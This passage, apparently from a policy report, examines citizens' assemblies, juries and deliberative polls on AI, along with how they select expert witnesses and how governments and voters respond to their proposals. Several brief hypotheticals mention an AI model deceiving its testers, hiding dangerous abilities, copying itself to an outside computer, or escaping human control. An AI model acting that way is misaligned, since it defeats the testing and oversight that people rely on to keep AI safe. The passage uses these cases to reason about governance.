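Other assemblies had or sought closer links to governments. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union describes a national panel that the Belgian foreign ministry organized while the country chaired meetings of EU governments. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes an Irish jury run by a platform of patient groups, scientists and industry.

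| | Belgium, 2024 | Snohomish County, 2026 | Ireland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How should AI develop in Europe, what are its risks and opportunities, and what should European players focus on for five years? | How should the county government use AI? | Should Ireland increase the use of AI in health care? |
| Sponsor | Federal government | A nonprofit, with money from five foundations and the county council's support | IPPOSI, the patient, science and industry platform |
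| Members | 60 | 40 selected, 29 at the final vote | 24 |
| Outcome | Nine key messages | 35 recommendations | 25 recommendations |
| Official response | Feedback planned for a closing ceremony | Council received the report and recognized the work | Still pending in February 2025 |

In Belgium, the organizers sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies (7.2 percent). They drew 60 people by lot. All 60 came to the first weekend, and only three dropped out later. Members first saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, and specialists then answered the members' questions. The assembly's nine messages covered work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human control of decisions.

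The European Parliament passed the AI Act between the panel's first and second weekends, so members were commenting on a law whose content was already settled. They were surprised that the Act did not treat deepfakes as high-risk and asked the EU to reclassify them. They also admitted that they had not reached a full view on economic power and suggested a separate panel on it. That was sensible, because meeting one weekend per month gave them little time to work out changes to taxation.

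Snohomish County gave its assembly a narrower job, and the county could carry out most of what the members proposed. The idea for the assembly came from reporting on how city officials in Washington state used ChatGPT. The county council passed a resolution supporting the assembly before it met. Civic Genius, a program of the National Civic League, ran the assembly and mailed 15,000 letters.

Sources differ on the number of members. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents deliberated, but Barrett and Greene report that 32 people came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. The organizers therefore lost more than a quarter of the group they had carefully balanced, mostly before it met.

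Members wanted the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI, to disclose when staff use it to answer emails, and to leave final decisions to people. They also wanted residents to be able to appeal if an algorithm harms them and to take legal action if the county leaks their data. An inspector could check compliance with most of these rules. Members came close to addressing how much risk is acceptable, which legislatures in California and Brussels left to companies. A group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 percent, while others preferred about 5 percent. The right limit depends on what the system does, since a 5 percent error rate that is tolerable in drafting emails would be terrible in handling emergency calls.

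The members presented their report in July 2026, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognized it. Councilmember Jared Mead had said that the council probably could not adopt everything, but filing the recommendations away would be a disappointment (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). An elected council that agrees in advance to consider an assembly's results gives the assembly a better claim to influence than the Swiss one had, though the council can still reject them.

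The Irish jury recruited its members through applications. Any adult living in the country could apply, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. More than 500 people expressed interest, 371 completed a detailed application, and an independent process drew 24 of them to match census data. The jurors met online six times and in person for one weekend.

The jurors rated each proposal on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A proposal passed if at least 80 percent chose one of the first three. This rule measures acceptance, which is close to this report's idea of legitimacy, but a proposal could pass without anyone liking it. The jurors called for a healthcare AI regulator with powers set by law, a national strategy by 2026, human oversight and better data security. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025)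 reports that they also called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland". In February 2025 they sent an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise.

Some people in Ireland want a national citizens' assembly on AI as a whole. Ireland has held several on other subjects, including one before the 2018 abortion referendum. Parliament sets up these assemblies and chooses their questions, so members would have a clearer mandate than IPPOSI's jurors and would not have to write to ministers to ask for attention. But EU law already settles much of what Ireland can require of AI companies. A national assembly could do more about subjects Ireland controls, such as AI in schools, hospitals and policing, or about the position the government should take in Brussels.

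The recommendations from all these places have a lot in common. Members want to know when they are dealing with a machine, and they want a person to be responsible for important decisions. They also repeatedly ask for expert bodies. The Swiss members proposed a federal office, the Irish jurors a regulator, and the Snohomish members an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff. The Belgian panel wanted governments to have independent experts as capable as those in industry, but it insisted that elected officials make the final decisions, a distinction between advising and ruling that Robert Dahl also made.

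### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll ends with a second survey instead of recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. A random sample of people answers a set of questions, reads balanced material, talks in small groups, questions specialists, and then answers the same questions again. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how people's opinions changed once they were better informed. Since participants don't have to agree on a text, a deliberative poll can include hundreds or thousands of people. Organizers often also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, to check whether opinions changed for some other reason, such as the news.

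In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum of this kind on AI chatbots. The 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should give advice and behave towards people. After deliberating, majorities in every country accepted that chatbots could use a person's past conversations to improve their answers, and could seem human, as long as users knew about it.

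In 2025, Meta and several other companies supported a later forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making purchases. The roughly 500 participants, from India and the United States, were fairly comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if a person had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

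Both forums produced conditions that a company could build into a product. But participants in a deliberative poll can answer only the questions they are given, so nobody could add one about whether Meta should be making these decisions at all. Abiri's criticism of Meta's Oversight Board would be a reason to ask that question.

The Belgian organizers borrowed the idea of asking the same questions before and after. Members answered on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

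| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The Swiss members also reported a more favorable view of AI by the end. Members may have found AI less frightening once they understood it, or the programs may have shown its benefits more vividly than its dangers. Neither organizer reports a control group, and the averages don't show which explanation is right. Oddly, the Belgian members hardly saw AI as a threat to employment by the end, yet they warned in their report of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Perhaps they thought governments would manage the change if they followed the panel's advice.

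### Who volunteers

The most common objection to lay panels is that the members select themselves. People who give up four days or three weekends to talk about AI probably care about it more than most people do. In Switzerland, only one in 40 people invited was willing to take part. The response rate was even lower for the Australian health jury. Pulse+IT's *Citizens’ jury convened for consumer view of AI in healthcare* reports that organizers invited 6,000 households, heard back from just over 100 and chose 30 people.

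Organizers can partly correct this. Belgium's organizers sent half of their letters to less well-off people, who volunteer less often. Even so, 47 percent of the members had some form of higher education, compared with a target of 41 percent, and only two of the 60 had stopped at primary school.

Organizers can also ask volunteers what they think about the subject. Climate Assembly UK, held in 2020, balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change. EPFL could have done the same for AI, since its questionnaire asked all 177 volunteers how they felt about the technology, but it balanced the group on other traits. That seems like a missed opportunity, and future organizers could easily include attitudes to AI.

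A second reply is that the alternatives are worse. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator in Snohomish, used to collect public comments on planning for a nearby city, and found that older, retired homeowners were often overrepresented. An assembly is better than a public hearing at including people who don't normally take part. That doesn't make it representative of the population, so its supporters shouldn't present its votes as poll results.

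### What 40 people can represent

Even with perfect recruitment, a poll of 40 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population would be missing from 13 percent of such samples, and from 29 percent of samples of 24 people, the size of the Irish jury. Quotas prevent this only for the traits they cover.

Supporters answer that an assembly's purpose is to find good arguments, and that one person with an unusual experience can change a discussion no matter how few others share it. That is true, but an organizer who says an assembly shows what "the people" want is making a claim about how many people hold a view.

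High voting thresholds partly make up for an assembly's small size. Suppose 24 of 29 randomly chosen members support a proposal. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 65 to 92 percent, so most residents would probably have supported it if they had gone through the same process. This calculation makes real assemblies look more reliable than they are, because their members volunteer and influence one another. But it shows that a small group can give useful evidence when opinion is lopsided. The interval is also far too wide to distinguish 79 percent support from 80 percent, although that difference decided the outcome of Snohomish's proposal on replacing employees.

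### What sponsors control

Sponsors can influence an assembly by choosing the question, speakers and schedule. EPFL hosted and partly funded the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors gave the main introduction. The members then asked the government for long-term funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one example. They may well have reached this view on their own. Universities were also the most trusted group in the earlier survey, where 57 percent of respondents had high trust in them to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies. Still, an oil company would face hard questions if it hosted an assembly on energy that then recommended public funding for its research.

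In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI, complained that the facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centers. The facilitators' reason was that the county had asked about its own use of AI. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix.

To guard against a sponsor with an interest in the result, organizers can have outside facilitators run the meetings, as in Switzerland, or have an independent panel oversee them, as in Ireland. They can also let members write their own text and ask them afterwards whether the process was fair. The Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Such a high rating makes crude manipulation unlikely, but members can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented to them.

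These safeguards do more to keep the discussion fair than the question. Before members arrive, the sponsor decides whether the question lets them say no, and a facilitator who does the job properly will keep them to that question. It would be better to let members change the question, or to have a body with no stake in the answer write it.

### Hardly anyone asked about frontier AI

The Irish jury dealt with health care, Snohomish with county services, and the Stanford forums with how AI products should behave. None of these bodies had to decide whether companies should release a frontier model, how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, or whether anyone should build superintelligence.

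The Belgian question about risks and opportunities was broad enough to include catastrophe, and the members came close to discussing it. Their report opens with a member's poem comparing AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. They cited agreements on nuclear weapons as a model for AI, and wanted humans to bear final responsibility in war. But they chose ethics, climate and social justice as the areas for global agreements, and proposed no limits on how capable AI may become. The organizers had also left out technical explanations of how AI works, on the grounds that the members' expertise was social and human. That choice makes sense for a discussion about schools, but it would leave a serious gap in one about whether people can control future models, because the experts disagree on that question.

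The organizers of the Swiss assembly knew from a survey beforehand that 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, while 59 percent were as concerned about job losses. In their opening statement, the assembly's members called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. Yet none of their 20 proposals would restrict the development of powerful models, while four deal with work.

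A partial exception is the People's Panel on AI, which the British campaign group Connected by Data ran during the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Its 11 members followed a week of public events held around the summit and, in response, called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens involved. But they did not choose between specific rules for frontier AI.

Most of these panels never had a reason to discuss catastrophic risk, and the Swiss members had four days to cover everything from copyright to cybercrime, so the panels don't show that informed citizens don't care about such risk. Their requests for human control also don't show support for strict limits on frontier models, because having a county employee check an AI system's decision about a permit has nothing to do with whether OpenAI may train a more powerful model.

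The sponsors' powers explain part of the gap. A county can't license frontier models, and a hospital regulator can't stop a laboratory in California from training one. An assembly on frontier AI would need a sponsor that could act on its answer, such as Congress or the EU, and a question as open as the Australian one. The question might be under what conditions, if any, companies may build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Members would hear from both worried and sceptical specialists and would have to decide what to do without being able to tell who was right.

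## How lay panels judge when experts disagree

Members of a lay panel can't check most of what they hear. If one specialist tells them that an AI model could deceive its testers and another calls this very unlikely, they can't run the experiments themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. Whoever chooses the specialists can therefore influence the panel's decision.

This influence may be large. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody et al., 2020) cites research in which information changed members' opinions more than any other part of the process. In one of these studies, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed a small Australian jury considering the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' views changed mostly while they were taking in information, before they formally began to deliberate.

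### Who chooses the witnesses

*Choosing Expert Speakers* (2017), by newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that runs lay panels, gives three reasons why a government that sets up a panel should not pick the witnesses itself. Decision-makers may not know which witnesses the panel members would find useful, their contacts may not cover every view, and people will suspect them of rigging the list even if they tried to be fair.

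Organizers usually ask an oversight group to make sure the evidence is balanced. Involve, a British charity that runs assemblies, describes an advisory group that checks whether the plans and materials are accurate and balanced. An oversight board chose the witnesses for three citizens' juries on Scottish wind farms, held in 2013 and 2014 with 47 members in total. Each jury heard from one neutral witness, two who favored wind farms and two who opposed them. Witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, answered questions for about 20, and then replied in writing to the jurors' remaining questions.

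Calling two witnesses on each side suits wind farms, which people can be for or against, but it would work less well for frontier AI. Some specialists fear that AI will escape human control, some worry more about the power of the companies that build it, and others think heavy regulation is the bigger danger. Equal time can also make a rare opinion look common, so a committee could give each camp equal time and then show panel members a survey of how many specialists hold each view.

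Roberts and colleagues prefer to give members more control over the choice of witnesses. They rank five methods from worst to best: selection by the body that commissioned the panel, selection by an oversight group, letting members decide how to find witnesses, letting them choose from a list, and letting them name the witnesses themselves. But members new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, and may pick witnesses who already agree with them. For AI, a list seems the best compromise. Few members could name a specialist in testing AI models, but they could notice if their last three speakers had all worked for AI companies.

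Organizers should also publish how they chose their expert witnesses. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, 2022) reviewed 23 panels and found that recruiting representative members received great attention. Roberts calls for open reporting on how witnesses are selected, too.

### The Dutch climate assembly

In 2025, the Netherlands held a national assembly of 175 residents on how people could eat, travel and use goods in ways that are better for the climate. The organizers let a wide range of interest groups and every party in parliament nominate experts, and the assembly's members chose whom to invite, according to a minister's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Vermeer (BBB)* (2025). The member of parliament who asked the questions was worried about the influence of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group. The group had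 nominated an expert, but the members did not choose that person.

When nominations are open and members make the choice, it is hard for any one group to control the list. But the organizers could still influence how members interpreted the evidence. In *Burgerberaad of boerenbedrog*, the economist Richard Tol describes testifying in March 2025 and complains about how the organizers treated another speaker, the sceptical science journalist Marcel Crok. They published "corrections" to three of Crok's statements. According to Tol, a draft of one correction cited a study that supported Crok, and the final version left the study out.

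Tol gives one side's account, but any assembly could run into the same problem. Somebody has to correct false statements, and on a disputed subject the fact-checker can end up deciding who is right. In an assembly on frontier AI, a fact-checker who marked "AI will probably escape human control" as false would be taking the sceptics' side. It would be safer to correct only what both camps agree is wrong, and to give members both camps' replies on everything else.

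The Dutch interior ministry commissioned an independent evaluation from researchers at three institutions. The ministry's summary, *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad*, reports that it was difficult to organize reliable and varied information on such a polarized subject. The researchers still concluded that members got enough information and had a relatively large say in which experts they consulted.

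In *The Experts the People Want*, Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik designed a survey experiment around the Dutch assembly to test whether people outside it would trust the evidence more if they knew that members had chosen the experts. Half of the respondents read that members had decided which information to receive and which experts to invite. The other half read only that experts had informed the members.

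Earlier experiments suggest that such details may not matter much. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, surveyed 2,992 people in Finland about a real climate jury. Telling respondents that jurors had learned about the issue and heard from experts did not raise their overall trust in the jury. Himmelroos and colleagues also cite an American study in which people saw a panel as less legitimate after learning that it had heard advocates for and against a proposal. A fair hearing may therefore improve a panel's judgement more than it improves public trust in the panel.

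### The science court

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a better way to establish the facts when politicians had to act before scientists agreed. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) explains that he distrusted scientific advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. Under his proposal, which journalists named the "science court", scientists from each side would cross-examine one another in front of scientist judges from outside the dispute. The judges could rule on how many cancers a dose of radiation would cause, but not on how many society should accept.

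President Ford's administration set up a task force on the science court, and leaders of the main American scientific societies endorsed an experiment. The plan faded after Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 with other priorities. Minnesota had meanwhile tried to use a science court in a dispute over a power line across farmland. Levie (2024) writes in *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* that the farmers rejected it as a ploy to give power to unelected experts. Nobody tested the full procedure on a major dispute.

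Some small trials did take place, however. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes one about whether high-voltage power lines were a health hazard. The scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur, a member of Ford's task force, asked the scientists who feared a hazard to list their factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable, but most of these opponents found a revised list much better.

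In trials like this one, experts usually disagreed about fewer facts than they had thought. Nobody could resolve the remaining disputes, mostly because the data didn't exist. Mazur concluded that the court didn't need judges, and that a referee could instead help the two sides list the facts they agreed on and those they disputed.

Both lists would help an AI panel, especially if the experts finished them before the members met. But they might not narrow the disagreement as much as Mazur found. The worried and sceptical groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together still disagreed widely at the end.

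Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. An AI company that expects to avoid regulation may likewise see no reason to send its best scientists. A legislature that wanted a serious hearing might have to require those scientists to attend.

### Adding a citizen jury

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would keep Kantrowitz's confrontation between experts but replace the scientist judges with a jury of randomly selected citizens. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk explains that scientists would defend two rival policies, such as a strict and a less strict lockdown, and question one another. The jurors would choose between the policies based on the evidence and their own political beliefs. Their verdict would be advisory, because Pamuk doesn't want a few randomly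 chosen people to take power away from everyone else.

Pamuk and Mazur disagree about whether a court can separate facts from values. Pamuk thinks it can't, because values affect which evidence scientists accept. Levie gives Pamuk's example of public health epidemiologists, who accept weaker evidence than clinical epidemiologists do because they would rather risk a false alarm than act too late. Mazur replies that separating facts from values was easy in practice. A court could ask whether chemicals leaking into a neighborhood had made people ill without asking what the government should do for them.

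Questions about AI vary in how factual they are. Whether novices completed more steps with a model's help than without it is close to a purely factual question, but whether the model is dangerous also depends on how much extra risk someone is willing to call a danger.

Mazur's trials also provide an argument for Pamuk's jury. If even scientist judges can't settle the remaining factual disputes, somebody still has to decide what to do without knowing which side is right, and scientific training is little help with that decision.

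Levie objects that Pamuk's plan could lend legitimacy to extreme views. Pamuk replies that open argument shows people the limits of the disagreement, since scientists who argue about vaccines don't call them hugely dangerous. This is less reassuring for AI, where respected researchers hold views close to both extremes. A choice between two policies can also leave out the best one. For example, a jury that had to choose between a ban and no regulation couldn't recommend safety standards, which most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred to both.

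### Do members learn, defer or polarize?

Psychologists have used mock trials to study how people judge opposing experts. In 1996, Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel published an experiment in which mock jurors watched a videotaped trial about whether a chemical had made someone ill. The researchers varied the credentials of a scientific witness and the complexity of the testimony. Strong credentials made the witness more persuasive only when the testimony was complex. The jurors seem to have relied on credentials when they couldn't follow the argument.

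An opposing expert doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera gave mock jurors a written trial in which one expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some jurors also read testimony from an opposing expert. This made them more sceptical of the first expert whether the research was sound or not, when ideally they would have discounted only the flawed research. Members of a real panel may do better because, unlike mock jurors, they can question the witnesses and spend several days on the subject.

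Studies of real panels suggest that a panel's design strongly affects how much experts sway its members. Newig reviewed 92 studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* and found substantial evidence that experts influence what members recommend. Deference and other forms of expert influence were strongest when time was short, the subject was highly technical, and the experts were too alike or their selection was not transparent. When members had more time, heard competing experts and had neutral facilitators, they could reinterpret what the experts told them and reach their own conclusions. Frontier AI is as technical as any subject an assembly has considered, so a four-day program like the Swiss one would probably be too short.

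Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. But the groups heard no opposing experts and had few members who disagreed with the rest.

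A 2019 deliberative poll called America in One Room used mixed groups and balanced material. It brought together 523 voters from across the country for a long weekend, while a control group of 844 did not deliberate. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for government savings bonds for newborns fell from 62 to 21 percent. In the Dutch assembly, most members became more understanding of people who disagreed with them. Mixed groups and balanced material therefore seem to protect against polarization, although people who agree more are not necessarily closer to the truth.

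### Can a panel be wiser than its members?

Condorcet's theorem shows that a panel can do better than a single member on questions that have a right answer. If 41 members judge independently and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time. The majority's chance falls to about 26 percent if each member has only a 45 percent chance, so the panel then does worse than a single member.

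But panel members hear the same witnesses, so they don't judge independently. Suppose 70 percent of briefings are sound and give each member a 70 percent chance of being right. The other 30 percent leave out something important and give each member only a 20 percent chance. On average, a member is right 55 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55). The majority of a large panel is almost always right after a sound briefing and almost always wrong after a misleading one, so it is right about 70 percent of the time. Adding members can't raise that figure, though it would if they judged independently.

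In this example, requiring 80 percent support would make matters worse. A true claim would get the required 33 of 41 votes after 9 percent of sound briefings, while a false one would get them after 56 percent of misleading briefings. Overall, the panel would endorse the false claim about 17 percent of the time and the true one about 7 percent. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the misleading briefing being more persuasive than the sound one. Still, a lopsided vote is good evidence only if the members had a fair account of the facts.

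In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore gives another reason to trust large, varied groups: people who think differently notice different things. Engineers who build an AI system for emergency calls might check how fast it responds. A nurse might know that people having a heart attack often complain of indigestion, and an immigrant might ask what happens when a caller speaks little English.

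Landemore relies partly on 2004 work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their computer model, problem solvers look for the highest of 2,000 spots on a circle. Each solver can jump ahead by only three distances, such as 2, 7 and 11 spots, and stops when none of these jumps leads higher. The next solver in the group carries on from there. Groups of ten randomly chosen solvers scored about two points higher on a 100-point scale than groups of the ten best individuals, who tended to use similar jumps and get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random group from a large enough population beats a group of the best individuals.

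The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial. One of its conditions is that whenever the group is stuck below the highest point, somebody in the population can find a higher one. A large enough random group will include all the people it needs, so it always reaches the highest point. The theorem compares this group with the "best individuals", who are all copies of a single solver that sometimes gets stuck.

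Thompson is right that this proves very little about real panels, though variety may still help them. The model also assumes that every solver can see whether a new point is higher than the last one. This assumption matters more for AI, because nobody can see in the same way whether a future AI system would stay under human control. A varied panel may therefore be good at finding overlooked problems and new proposals, but no better than anyone else at telling which forecaster is right.

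The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further and questions whether uninformed people should have political power at all. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently, just as defendants have a right not to be imprisoned by jurors who ignored the evidence. Voters have little reason to become informed, because one vote almost never changes an election. Brennan therefore suggests experimenting with epistocracy, or rule by the informed, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge.

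Lay panels partly meet this objection. Each member has one vote in 41 instead of one in millions, and organizers provide the time, information and often the pay that make learning worthwhile. Brennan's remedy, a test for voters, also suits frontier AI badly. The Future of Life Institute's quiz on what AI can do partly measured how much people feared AI, and a voter test could have the same flaw. Even a perfect test would only select well-informed people, who already disagree about AI. But Brennan's demand for competence is a good reason not to let a panel decide technical facts by majority vote.

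### What to ask a panel, and what to leave to specialists

*Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* similarly concludes that experts inevitably steer the results of citizen engagement because climate policy requires so much technical knowledge, so it may be better to ask citizens about values. Goda Perlaviciute, who was on the Dutch assembly's scientific board, regards citizens as experts on their own values, according to EP Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly*.

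A lay panel is well suited to deciding what a society wants from AI and how much risk it should accept in return. These are largely moral questions, and experts have no special authority to answer them, as Dahl argued about nuclear weapons. The questions also rarely need answers within hours, so a panel usually has time to deliberate.

Lay panels are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. Suppose a company finds that a model has copied itself to an outside computer. Engineers have to work out quickly how it got there and whether it could happen again, and sharing the details widely could help someone else exploit the same weakness. A panel would be too slow and would have to take the engineers' word for most of what it heard.

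Officials may also have to order a shutdown before anyone can debate it. But a panel could help set limits on that power in advance by recommending how long an order may last without the legislature's approval, and whether it may cut off a hospital that relies on the model. After a shutdown, a panel could review whether officials had stayed within those limits and given honest reasons, but investigators would first need to establish the technical facts.

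The boundary between these tasks isn't always clear. In *The politics of expertise in the covid-19 pandemic*, Leruth and Tortola (2025) start from the principle that politics should set the ends of policy and experts the means, but point out that the two often overlap. A panel can't sensibly choose a limit on risk without knowing what it would cost to meet. Specialists should therefore be able to tell members what a draft recommendation would do, and members should then be able to revise the draft.

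A good example is whether a company may use a new model to help build its successor before outsiders have tested it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict this, and different parts of the question are for different people to answer.

| Part of the question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Could the model hide dangerous abilities from its testers? | Specialists, as far as the tests allow |
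| How long would useful tests take? | Specialists |
| Would a careless rival overtake the company during the wait? | Specialists, though they can only estimate it |
| How much extra risk is acceptable for faster progress in areas such as medicine? | The panel |
| Does the company have to show that the model is safe, or does the regulator have to show that it is dangerous? | The panel |
| What should happen if the testers still disagree when the wait ends? | The panel |

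Suppose the panel will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that going ahead leads to a loss of control. Some testers put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and others at 1 in 1,000,000. The panel's limit doesn't settle whether the company may proceed, because that depends on which testers the regulator believes.

The panel also needs a rule for when testers disagree. It might recommend that the company wait longer if at least three of ten testers put the risk above the limit. If one were enough, a single alarmed tester could stop the work. If it took six, the company could go ahead even if five testers thought the risk was too high. Choosing the number means weighing a needless delay against a possible disaster, and members can do that without knowing which testers are right. But the rule would offer little protection if the company could pick the testers, so the panel would also have to recommend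 who appoints them.

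## Whether the public and governments accept what an assembly recommends

Suppose a lay panel hears both camps of AI specialists and agrees on how much risk companies may take. Its members know why they chose that limit, but the millions of other people who would have to live with it neither heard the evidence nor chose the members.

### Lafont's objection

For this reason, the philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes letting lay panels make binding decisions, which she thinks would force everyone else into "blind deference". In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) explains that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, unlike one who elects a candidate with similar values. She thinks people outside a panel are in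 the coin-tosser's position, because some members share their values, others don't, and outsiders can't tell in advance which side will win.

Lafont accepts that someone who knows nothing about testing AI models can sensibly follow an adviser who wants the same things from AI. But panels that usually got things right still wouldn't satisfy her. Laws force people to act, so the people who make them owe everyone else reasons that address their actual views, even mistaken ones. In effect, she asks what gives 100 people chosen by lot authority over everyone else, as Estlund asked of experts.

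This is awkward for AI, because lay panels are best suited to questions about values, and those are the questions on which people outside the panel have the most reason to care whether its members think as they do.

Robert Goodin replies that people don't defer blindly if they have good grounds for trusting a procedure. Lafont answers that a decision can be correct and still clash with someone's values. She adds that freely choosing to obey doesn't give people a say in the decision, since they could also freely choose a dictator whom they had the right to remove later.

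James Fishkin makes the more practical reply that a government has to listen to some version of public opinion, and the usual alternative to a deliberative poll is an ordinary poll of people who have barely thought about the subject. In a Japanese deliberative poll in 2011, support for moving to private pension accounts fell from 69 to 29 percent, apparently because participants didn't want to carry the investment risk themselves. People who weren't there can judge that reason for themselves. Fishkin's reply is a good one if the government treats the poll as advice, but it is weaker if the participants' vote becomes law, because outsiders who find the reason unconvincing then have no further say.

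Lafont also claims that unless a panel is unanimous, outsiders have no more reason to think that the majority shares their values than that the minority does. This goes too far, because if 80 percent of a representative panel supports a limit on risk, a randomly chosen outsider would have roughly an 80 percent chance of agreeing after the same preparation. After an 11 to 9 vote, the chance would be only 55 percent. Lafont's objection is strongest for people who know they differ from most of the population, such as members of a small religious group, because they can't rely on the average.

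She gives another reason for caution about using a referendum to test endorsement. If a panel's recommendation would otherwise win with 65 percent, but gets 80 percent because people with no opinion copy the panel, the result would partly measure trust in the panel and make the rule's opponents look more isolated than they are.

Lafont would still let lay panels brief voters before a referendum, help campaigners challenge a policy, or alert the public to a new issue. She also likes a proposal under which citizens could start an assembly whose recommendations would go to parliament. Nearly all assemblies on AI so far have been advisory, so her objection applies to them only if a government presents their votes as the people's verdict.

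### When voters had the last word

Some governments have put an assembly's proposal to a referendum, which tests directly whether the wider public accepts it.

| Referendum | Did the question follow the assembly's proposal? | Voted yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland 2018, abortion | Yes | 66.4% | Passed |
| Ireland 2024, family | Partly | 32.3% | Failed |
| Ireland 2024, care | No, it was weaker | 26.1% | Failed |
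| British Columbia 2005, voting system | Yes | 57.7% | Failed (needed 60%) |
| Ontario 2007, voting system | Yes | 36.9% | Failed (needed 60%) |
| British Columbia 2009, voting system | Yes | 39.1% | Failed (needed 60%) |

Ireland's constitution used to ban nearly all abortions. An assembly of 99 residents, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the subject in 2016 and 2017, and 64 percent of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee then examined the assembly's proposals, and the government published an outline of the law it would pass if voters removed the ban, which they did in May 2018.

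The assembly answered more detailed questions than the referendum asked, so the similar percentages don't show that it predicted the vote accurately. It probably influenced politicians more than voters. In an exit poll, about three-quarters of voters said they had not changed their minds on abortion in the previous five years. The assembly gave politicians evidence that a cross-section of the public, after hearing both sides, would go further than many of them had dared to propose.

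The 2024 referendums came from a different assembly, on gender equality. The constitution refers to a woman's "life within the home", and the assembly wanted to replace this with a duty on the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care at home and in the wider community. The government proposed only that the state would "strive" to support care that family members give one another. Some disability campaigners complained that this left the burden on families. The assembly had also asked for the constitution to protect families that aren't based on marriage. The government's wording covered "durable relationships", and opponents asked what made a relationship durable.

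Voters rejected both texts by large margins, although most of the big parties supported them. Nobody knows whether the assembly's own wording would have won, because it wasn't on the ballot, and some people would have opposed any change. But a government that rewrites an assembly's proposal can't expect the assembly's reputation to win support for the new version. The same could happen with AI if a panel recommended requiring a regulator to refuse a license to any model above some level of risk, and parliament only allowed the regulator to refuse.

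British Columbia, in Canada, put its assembly's proposal to voters unchanged. The assembly's 160 residents spent most of 2004 studying voting systems, then voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates and each district elects several. The next year 57.7 percent of voters supported the proposal, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had required 60 percent. When the province voted on the same system again in 2009, the assembly was long over and both sides had public money for their campaigns. Support fell to 39.1 percent. Ontario's assembly backed a different system by 94 to 8, but almost two-thirds of voters rejected it.

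An assembly's near-unanimity is therefore a poor guide to how the public will vote. The members had months to learn about voting systems, unlike most voters. Lafont (2017) points out that if the public has to approve a panel's proposal without knowing the panel's reasons, it will decide based on the uninformed opinions the panel was supposed to improve on.

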